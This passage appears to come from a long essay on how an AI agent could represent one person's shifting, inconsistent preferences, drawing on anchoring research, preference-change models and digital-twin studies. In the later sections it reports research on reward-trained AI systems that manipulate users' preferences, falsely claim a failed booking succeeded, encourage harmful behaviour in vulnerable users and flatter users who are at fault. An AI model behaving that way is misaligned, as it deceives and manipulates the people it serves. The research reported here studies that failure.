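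The same thing happens with public policy. In another study Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. An agent voting on such a measure could claim majority support for either programme, depending on which question it had asked.

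Some evidence suggests that people may have stable preferences even when their choices are inconsistent. Economists eventually made the reversals between bets disappear in experimental markets, where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have discovered what they wanted all along, or they may only have learned to avoid penalties. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their earlier levels within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, but the return also suggests that something more stable lies underneath, at least for the decisions they studied.

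### Is there a rational self inside?

Infante and colleagues object on philosophical grounds that economists who correct people's choices imagine an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell causes the mistakes, and the economist tries to work out what the inner agent would have chosen. But nobody, they argue, has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

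In one thought experiment, Joe takes cream cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would help his health, but he may still be unable to judge which is better overall. If so, he can follow Joe's inclination to take whichever is more prominent without making an error of reasoning. If he instead decides that rationality requires a fixed ranking, he may have to make one up, and an AI agent has little reason to treat that ranking as Joe's.

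In a well-known experiment with coffee mugs, students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers' price is too high or the choosers' price is too low.

A person can arrive at a preference by thinking harder, but that doesn't show they already had it. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, gave inconsistent answers to Allais's lottery problems. He then redescribed the lotteries as sets of numbered tickets, found that he still preferred a certain $500,000 to a good chance of more, and changed his other answer to match. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that nothing shows this line of thought leads to the one correct answer.

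*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but coherence alone is a weak guide for an AI agent, because Dana's buying and selling prices for the mug would be coherent if both were $3.12 or if both were $7.12.

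The critique also applies less well to someone who struggles with herself. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two competing systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. If Dana keeps trying to diet and asks friends not to bring cake, she is more like the drug user than like Joe, who just takes whatever is at the front.

Infante and colleagues also consider professionals who have to act. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers and use it to decide. Infante and colleagues call this "regularisation" and accept it, as long as nobody claims that the model has uncovered the patient's true preferences. Dana's agent is in a similar position when it can't reach her before a vote closes on Friday.

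### Consistent answers around an arbitrary starting point

People's answers may be orderly even if their preferences are invented. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that the prices people say they would pay can be orderly and still depend on an arbitrary number. In their first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

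The other five experiments used a loud, unpleasant noise that people heard before they valued it. In four of them, participants said how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. In the fifth, they traded it against a drink of vinegar and Gatorade.

| Participants | What they valued | Arbitrary number | Average with low number | Average with high number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Keyboard | Last two digits of social security number | $16 | $56 |
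| 132 | Noise for 10–60 seconds | 10¢ or 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| 90 | Noise for 100–600 seconds | First three digits of social security number | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 53 | Noise for 10–60 seconds, in an auction | 10¢ or $1 | 8¢ paid | 59¢ paid |
| 44 | Last of three different noises | 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ or the reverse order | 45¢ if 10¢ came first | 63¢ if 90¢ came first |
| 59 | Longest noise they would accept to avoid the drink | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

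Experience didn't remove the effect of the starting number. In the 132-person experiment, the gap between the groups persisted over nine rounds. In the auctions, bids within each group moved closer together, but they settled around different prices depending on the group's starting number. The effect may persist because the first number people see has the most influence. In the experiment with three noises, everyone had considered the same three amounts by the last noise, but the one they saw first still influenced them most. Ariely and colleagues think that people treat their first answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it.

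Some comparisons stayed stable. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. People asked for more money to hear longer noises, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were about the same whichever number they had started with. When 90 students ranked the noise among everyday annoyances such as missing a bus, their starting number had no detectable effect on where they placed it. An agent could therefore trust Dana's ranking of two wines more than the price she says she would pay for either. Even rankings have limits, because *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports cases in which people who had sampled an experience still didn't know whether it was good or bad.

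The size of the effect is uncertain. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, discusses an attempt to repeat the 132-person experiment. The repeat found an effect about half as large, but its estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or larger than the original estimate. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes another team that found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis's *Anchoring in economics* reports a combined analysis of 53 studies that found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early work. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. The dramatic keyboard prices are therefore a poor guide to how much an arbitrary number usually matters.

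Even a smaller effect undermines the common practice of checking an agent's model by how well it fits a person's behaviour. If Dana's spending on wine rises and falls sensibly with quality and price, the model will fit well. It would fit just as well if all the prices she was willing to pay depended on the first bottle a shop happened to show her.

### Testing one kind of decision at a time

Whether behaviour can show what an inconsistent person wants may depend on the kind of choice. When everyone accepts an outside standard, such as the price of identical electricity, an agent can identify mistakes by comparing the person's choices with that standard. There may be no such standard for choosing cake.

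Elsewhere, the most informative test would be to randomly vary the first price or wording people see, let them gain experience with the product, and measure whether the groups converge. If they do, it becomes more plausible that the early differences were errors around a real preference. The groups have to start from different numbers because bids that converge within a single group, as in the auctions, can be mistaken for the discovery of a true value.

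Dana's agent can run a smaller version on her. It could ask about next week's dessert after lunch one day and before dinner on another, change the order of the options, and wait a week between questions. It could also show her the conflict between her orders and what she eats, presenting the case for fruit first on one occasion and the case for cake first on another. The agent has good reason to treat the cake as a lapse if she keeps choosing fruit whether or not she is hungry, but not if her answer changes with her appetite or the last argument she read.

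These tests rely on their own normative assumption, that an answer is closer to what Dana wants if it survives changes in hunger, wording and argument. No experiment can prove this, but the agent can state the assumption and ask Dana whether she accepts it. If she does, and her votes on the seventh emissions proposal still split two to two across four wordings, the agent has no grounds for calling either answer a mistake.

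## Which preferences count when they change?

Waiting a week before repeating a question shows whether Dana's answer depends on her mood, but it also gives her time to change her mind. If she rejects emissions disclosure in March and supports it in April, her agent has to work out whether one answer was a mistake or her preference changed. If her preference changed, the agent must also decide whether to act on the old one or the new one. That decision is harder if the agent's own advice caused the change.

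### Measuring change in kidney decisions

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people chose between two hypothetical patients at a time. Each patient was described by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The study had five sessions about two days apart, each with 60 comparisons. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

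Every session showed six of the comparisons twice, reordering the features and the two patients so that people wouldn't recognise them. The features favoured one patient seven to one in the easiest comparisons and split four to four in the hardest. Between the two showings, 6–20% of answers changed, mostly on the harder comparisons.

To look for changes in how people reasoned, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, with a weight for every feature. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how far their agreement exceeded chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). Dividing people at the median on both measures gave four groups:

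| Answers to repeated questions | Fitted model | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on the features that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also came to use fewer features, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, with many features in use throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large shifts in the weight given to each feature |

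The 55 people with unstable answers but a stable model seem to have a settled way of deciding but make random errors when they apply it. The 196 with stable answers came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. An agent should follow their later answers if they had learned what mattered to them, and their earlier answers if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a particular person changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

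Keswani and colleagues' measure of changed reasoning also picks up noise. A model fitted to 60 error-prone answers will differ from one session to the next even if the person's reasons stay the same, which may be why the two kinds of instability tended to occur together (a correlation of 0.65). They argue that changed answers aren't just random, because people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult. But noisy rationality predicts this too, because close choices produce the most random errors.

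Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict answers that people don't repeat. In three of four tests, the error for people who were unstable on both measures also grew with the number of questions since training. An agent that learned Dana's views once could therefore become less accurate even if its software didn't change. The study lasted about two weeks at most and used imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about how views change over years.

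An agent could estimate the amount of real change by comparing short gaps with long ones. Suppose Dana contradicts herself on 10% of questions repeated on the same day and 25% of questions repeated a year later. If c is the share of her yes-or-no views that have really changed, then:

0.25 = 0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × c

The 0.90 allows for errors that hide a real change. Solving the equation gives c = 0.19, so about a fifth of her views have changed and the other contradictions are noise. The calculation doesn't identify which views changed, so the agent would still have to ask her about the ones that matter.

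### Four rules for a person who has changed

Suppose the agent is confident that Dana now wants something different. It could follow one of four rules:

- follow her latest preferences
- keep to an earlier commitment, if she made one
- weigh her earlier and later preferences together
- accept a change only if she endorses it

Following a person's latest preferences is the natural default. Dana has to live with the school bond now, so her views from two years ago shouldn't decide her vote. But with hyperbolic discounting, her latest preference on payday is one she expected and tried to guard against. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A woman tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

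The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in 1984. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing and of the later man as someone else. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

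An AI agent with the power to revoke the document would obey the older man under the first rule and refuse him under the second. Parfit thought the wife could reasonably believe that only the young man could release her from the promise. The opposing argument is that the older man is thinking clearly and may have good reasons for his new view. Letting his 25-year-old self bind him for life assumes that any later change in his views would be for the worse.

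The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of what her past, present and expected future selves value (summarised in Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*). If giving the land away is worth +10 to the young man and −10 to the older one, the two values cancel out under equal weights. Weighting each self by how long he lasts would favour the older man if he lives another forty years. Neither man chose these weights, and each would probably set them in his own favour.

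The endorsement rule gives a clear answer when a person's earlier and later selves agree about the change. If Dana takes a course to learn to enjoy opera, and is later glad that she enjoys it, her agent can buy her opera tickets. But the young nobleman calls his change corruption, while his older self may call it growing up. Asking what both would say after more reflection brings back the problems with extrapolated volition.

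Advance directives, which set out the medical care people want if they become unable to decide, raise the same conflict for a person who can no longer judge the change. In 1993 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. Dworkin supposed that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she now catches pneumonia, her doctors must choose between following the directive and treating a patient who enjoys her days. Dworkin thought they should in principle follow the directive, because she wrote it when she could still judge what made her life as a whole go well. Rebecca Dresser, another legal scholar, objected that following it could end a life Margo now values, and that people who sign directives are often poor at imagining what the illness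 will be like.

The endorsement rule doesn't settle this case because Margo can't compare her two sets of preferences. An earlier commitment therefore has more authority in her case than in the nobleman's, though Dresser's objection still matters. Most of Dana's changes are more like the nobleman's, since she can explain why she now supports borrowing. Her agent should normally follow her latest view on these.

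When she does want to bind herself, the agent can ask in advance what should release it from the commitment. She might decide that it should order fast food only if she still wants it three days later. The waiting period protects her against a craving or a payday impulse but still lets her change her mind for good. It wouldn't have satisfied the young nobleman, because he feared a lasting change.

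### When the agent causes the change

An agent that chooses what Dana reads, hears and buys may also change what she wants. Suppose it picks her music. Policy K keeps her tastes as they are, and policy S alters them. Each policy has one value by her original taste and another by the altered taste:

| Policy | Value by original taste | Value by altered taste |
|---|---|---|
| K (keep) | 6 | 3 |
| S (shift) | 2 | 9 |

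The better policy depends on who judges:

- Dana's original self prefers K, by 6 to 2.
- If the self that each policy produces does the judging, S wins by 9 to 6.
- With equal weights on both tastes, S wins by 11 to 9.
- If both tastes must agree, neither policy wins.

Under a weighted mix, K wins only if the original taste gets more than 60% of the weight. This assumes that the two selves' numbers are comparable. If the altered Dana uses numbers twice as large for the same enjoyment, halving them gives K a total of 7.5 and S a total of 6.5, so K wins instead of S under equal weights.

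An agent that maximises Dana's satisfaction ratings would choose S, even without any intention to manipulate her, because she would end up giving it 9 instead of 6. We can't tell from these numbers whether she should object. With S, she might learn to enjoy jazz that she used to find difficult, or she might get hooked on a few songs until everything else bores her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where an objectionable influence can seem welcome if the same mathematics is given a different story.

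### A model of preferences that an AI can influence

Carroll and colleagues generalise the problem. Standard reinforcement learning tracks the state of the world, s, and uses one fixed reward function. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person, and each cognitive state has its own reward function:

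- the next (s, θ) depends on the current (s, θ) and the agent's action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how good a step from s to s′ is, as judged by someone in state θ

They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. The choice between K and S is ambiguous in this sense, and so is their example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. At first he rates seeing one at −100, but once he believes them he rates each further one at +100. An agent that maximizes the sum of his ratings gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

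The same thing happens with Dana's music if the numbers are monthly and her taste shifts after one month of S. In the first month, S scores 2 and K scores 6. After two months, S totals 11 and K totals 12. After three months, S totals 20 and K totals 18, so an agent that plans three months ahead chooses S. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If her long-run average satisfaction after the change is higher than the best she could get without it, an agent that adds up her satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

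Making the agent short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait briefly raises a reader's satisfaction but then makes her distrust later recommendations. An agent that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it doesn't account for the lost trust, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight notions of what it means for an AI to serve a person who can change:

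| Notion | Whose preferences judge the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, applied to everything after | Can lock in her old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the AI | Rules out help in improving on those preferences, and can still influence her |
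| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could reach, which must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

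All eight objectives either permit influence that seems objectionable or are too cautious to be useful. Optimizing real-time reward resembles how recommender systems learn from clicks, and optimizing final reward resembles how chatbots are usually trained, with people rating an answer after reading it.

An agent that acts on a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence her. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step of his life at −10.

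An agent can also hold someone back by serving an outdated picture of her. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, modelled people whose AI assistants learn their values over time and pull them back towards what they used to think. If other people's influence and random changes are left out, their equations imply this lag behind changing circumstances:

lag = (speed of change / w) × (1 + α / λ)

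Here w is how quickly a person learns from her circumstances, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. If α is twice λ, her values trail three times as far behind as they would without the assistant. This pull is an assumption of the model, not a measurement from real people, but the result suggests Dana's agent should update its record of her at least as fast as it influences her.

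ParetoUD is closest to the rule of acting only where her preferences agree. It rejects S because her original taste rates S below K, so she keeps her current music if K counts as inaction. But it also gives a veto to every self that the AI could turn her into. Bob's agent has to satisfy both the current Bob and the conspiracy theorist he might become, and the only policy that satisfies both is to do nothing. The more ways an agent can change someone, the more possible selves it has to satisfy and the less it may do.

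These results come from small invented examples. They prove that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would in practice. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the reward functions and how they change, and it can't directly represent what someone thinks about being influenced, such as wanting to learn to love opera or resenting being steered. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self they are helping.

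### How much AI systems change people's views

The best recent experiment found that covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end, people in one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

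The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on payments of $1,500 a month, these shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Opportunities for covert persuasion were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views didn't change any more. The people the chatbot was meant to persuade also rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

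Velez and colleagues point out that their chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained and that participants knew they were in a study. The researchers also chose an issue on which views should be easy to move. The result is reassuring about general chatbots, but less so about an agent that votes for someone. Discussing Dana's votes is her agent's job, so it doesn't have to wait for politics to come up. Their conversations would be more like the open condition, although an agent that explains a measure has no instruction to argue against her. The researchers also measured views in the open condition right after the conversation, so the effect may fade. In another test in the same study, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

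AI systems can also shift preferences without arguing for anything. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for such conversations in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had originally wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they were personal.

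Such a shift can happen without manipulation. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, so many may have corrected a false belief. An informed-preference standard would then give the new choice more weight than the old one. But each conversation with an AI also makes another more likely, and someone who stops confiding in people gets fewer chances to correct her beliefs about them.

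### Training on users' reactions

Training an agent on users' reactions rewards it for whatever gets a good reaction, including changing the users themselves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one version of this risk "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. The paper's argument is theoretical, but in experiments with simulated users, models have learned to exploit feedback.

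Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on simulated approval and disapproval. When a ticket booking failed, the model learned to tell the user it had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The model behaved normally with the rest, so the problem would be hard to find by checking typical conversations.

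A model that can't tell its users apart may lower its standards for everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on reactions from simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the simulated users, the model became 3–4 percentage points more likely to tell people who were at fault that they weren't.

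Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Across the versions trained with the most validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault people who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. The model approved more readily, though it was no worse at identifying who was at fault. The users in both studies were simulated and the models were small, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial systems. But if they do, Dana could ask her agent for frank advice about her votes and still get flattery it learned from other customers.

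### A proposal to govern how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should set limits on how they do it. They describe preferences as having four layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal commitments to broad values. An agent would still try to improve the person's life as a whole, but only within five constraints:

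- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set her short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should approve of the course of events when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it may move her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

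The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as final reward. It asks the person at the end of the process, so policy S passes if the Dana it produces is happy with her new taste. Kanwal and Tran would combine it with the limit on influence, which therefore does most of the work of preventing manipulation. They define that limit by comparing her expected preferences with the agent and under some baseline:

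total influence = sum over time of the distance between the two expected preferences ≤ B

They also cap the distance at each moment to limit how fast an agent can change someone. But as written, the cap limits how large the distance gets, not how fast it grows, so an agent could make the full permitted change on the first day. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influence in opposite directions. If Dana's preference is a point on a scale and the agent pushes her towards either end at random, her expected position stays the same and the agent stays within the cap. Developers could fix both problems by limiting the change from one step to the next and comparing the full range of likely outcomes.

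The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because the limit would then restrict help as well as manipulation. They leave others to choose the baseline, set the size of B and decide how to measure each constraint.

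Randomised experiments are one way to estimate a baseline. The control group in the study by Velez and colleagues shows how views on basic income moved when the chatbot wasn't instructed to change them. A regulator could require a similar comparison before a company gives a voting agent to millions of people. The comparison would show whether the agent pushes people towards one side on average, but it couldn't show what Dana would have come to want without the agent.

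## How well can current systems predict one person's answers?

Whichever of Dana's preferences her agent decides to follow, it often has to predict what she would say about something nobody has asked her. Researchers test such predictions with digital twins, language models that receive one person's data and answer as that person would. A twin's accuracy means little until we compare it with three other scores:

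- chance, the score of random answers
- a generic prediction, which is the same for everyone or for everyone with the same demographics
- the person's own answers when she takes the same questions again

A twin may beat chance without capturing anything specific to Dana, because most people agree on many questions. In the lottery experiment, for example, agents given no information about the person were still right 65% of the time. The models in the Brazilian study were also generic predictors, and the Stanford class compared its agents only with a coin toss.

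No twin can predict a person's random slips, so even the best predictor has a maximum score, called the retest ceiling. This ceiling is usually somewhat higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers, because the earlier answer contains noise too. Suppose Dana gives the same answer to a repeated yes-or-no question 80% of the time. If her errors are independent, each answer differs from her settled view about 11% of the time. A twin that knew her settled view would therefore predict her next answer correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 80% for a prediction based on her earlier answer.

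### Nineteen studies of digital twins

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of data for building digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and background. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports the first results, in which the twins scored 71.7% on questions held back from them, about 88% of people's own retest score.

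Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, gave the twins a harder test. The team, mostly at Columbia University, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and registered its measures in advance. The 1,784 people who took part answered questions with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Their twins, which ran mainly on GPT-4.1, read all their earlier answers and then took the same new studies. The main score was:

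accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's / range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also measured how strongly the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they represented.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
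| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The first results from Twin-2K-500 imply a retest score of about 0.817. The twins scored 0.748, which is 92% of that, but random answers reach 77%. The twins close about 63% of the gap between random answers and the retest score, while a model with no information about the person closes 56%. The twins close only 17% of the gap between that generic model and the retest score. These percentages are rough because the retest score came from the earlier tasks, not from the 19 new studies.

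The 500 answers gave no significant gain in accuracy over the 14 demographic facts but improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both and misses each by one point. A twin model might predict 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts them in the right order.

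A correlation of about 0.2 is still low. If the answers followed bell curves, a twin model with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for the demographic model and 50% for a coin toss. Ranking people's answers correctly also isn't enough for a delegate. If Dana rates a proposal at 4 and would vote for anything she rates at 5 or more, a twin that predicts a 5 will cast the wrong vote.

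Correlations were lower for political outcomes and for questions with a socially desirable answer. Some errors were also systematic. On average, the twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare, more favourable to government regulation of fees and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. A voting agent with such a bias would tend to make the same mistake for many people.

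### Separating stable views from noise

A low correlation could mean that twins miss what makes people different, or that people's answers are too noisy for anyone to predict. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used repeated answers to separate these explanations. It first subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. Suppose people rate a school bond at 60 out of 100 on average, and Dana rates it at 85 in March and 75 in April. Her answers are 25 and 15 points above average. Whatever repeats across the two months is stable signal, and the rest is noise.

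Two answers from one person can't show exactly where the line falls, but thousands of pairs can. In Twin-2K-500, people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues divided the variation around the average answers into three parts:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| General tendency to give higher or lower answers | 6.4% |
| Stable views on particular questions | 54.8% |
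| Noise | 38.8% |

The first two shares add up to 61.2%, which is the retest ceiling for this measure, the most variation any predictor could explain. The twins explained only 5.3%, or about 9% of the ceiling, so most of the variation they didn't explain was stable.

They did worst at predicting the person's stable views on particular questions, which are what a delegate most needs to know. The model recovered about 10% of this signal, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The earlier answers recovered less than 100% because they also contained noise.

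Simply guessing that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the twins. In Twin-2K-500, this method scored 75.6 out of 100, compared with 72.7 for the language model and 81.6 for people's own repeat answers. It also scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher than the model in the other three datasets that Ahn and colleagues tested. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the average came from other people's answers to the same question. Dana's agent would need a poll to use this method on a new ballot measure. But the result shows that a twin can score well on accuracy without distinguishing one person from another.

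Part of the problem seems to be how the model uses the data. Using the same records, ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 15.4% of the variation, almost three times as much as the language model. The regression too learned from other people's answers to the target question, which an agent facing a new question might not have.

The results also varied greatly by subject. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the model recovered about a quarter of their stable views on particular questions, but on 29 other questions it recovered less than 1%. In contrast to the policy result, the mega-study's political results were weak, which may be because it asked different kinds of questions. Party and ideology are good guides to whether someone supports a familiar policy, but they probably help less with some of the mega-study's questions, such as how people feel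 about someone who donates to both parties.

### Twins built from two-hour interviews

The best-known favourable result comes from a Stanford-led study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and backgrounds, and answered them again two weeks later. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the original result, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, agents built from the interviews reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

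That percentage has the same weakness as the 92% in the mega-study, because a generic prediction would also score well on it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a later version of the analysis in which the interviews reached 83% and demographics alone reached 74%. In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a revision that used Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the baselines separately:

| Prediction | Answers matched |
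|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.0% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The twins given both interviews and survey answers reached 92% of the retest score, the same percentage as the Columbia twins. But they closed 67% of the gap between the score from always guessing the most common answer and the retest score, and twins given only interviews closed half of it, so they had clearly learned something about individuals. In a check on 200 people, the twins with both kinds of data matched their own person's answers on 73% of questions and the answers of a model with no personal information on 64%. In the mega-study, however, the twins' answers were closer to the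 generic model's than to the people's.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The General Social Survey covers work, family, religion and long-held opinions, which also come up when people are interviewed about their lives. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too closely with others or with the interview. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. In the original analysis with GPT-4o, the twins were right 97% of the time about marital status, 67% about the death penalty and 33% about spending on space exploration.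 An average over all these questions is a poor guide to how well a twin would vote in a person's place.

The Columbia team deliberately tested its twins on new material, so they had to apply what they had read to unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues' twins also failed a similar test. Participants played five economic games for real money, in which they could share with or trust a stranger, or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins given interviews and surveys, 0.27 for twins given only demographics, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. When people played again, their own choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average.

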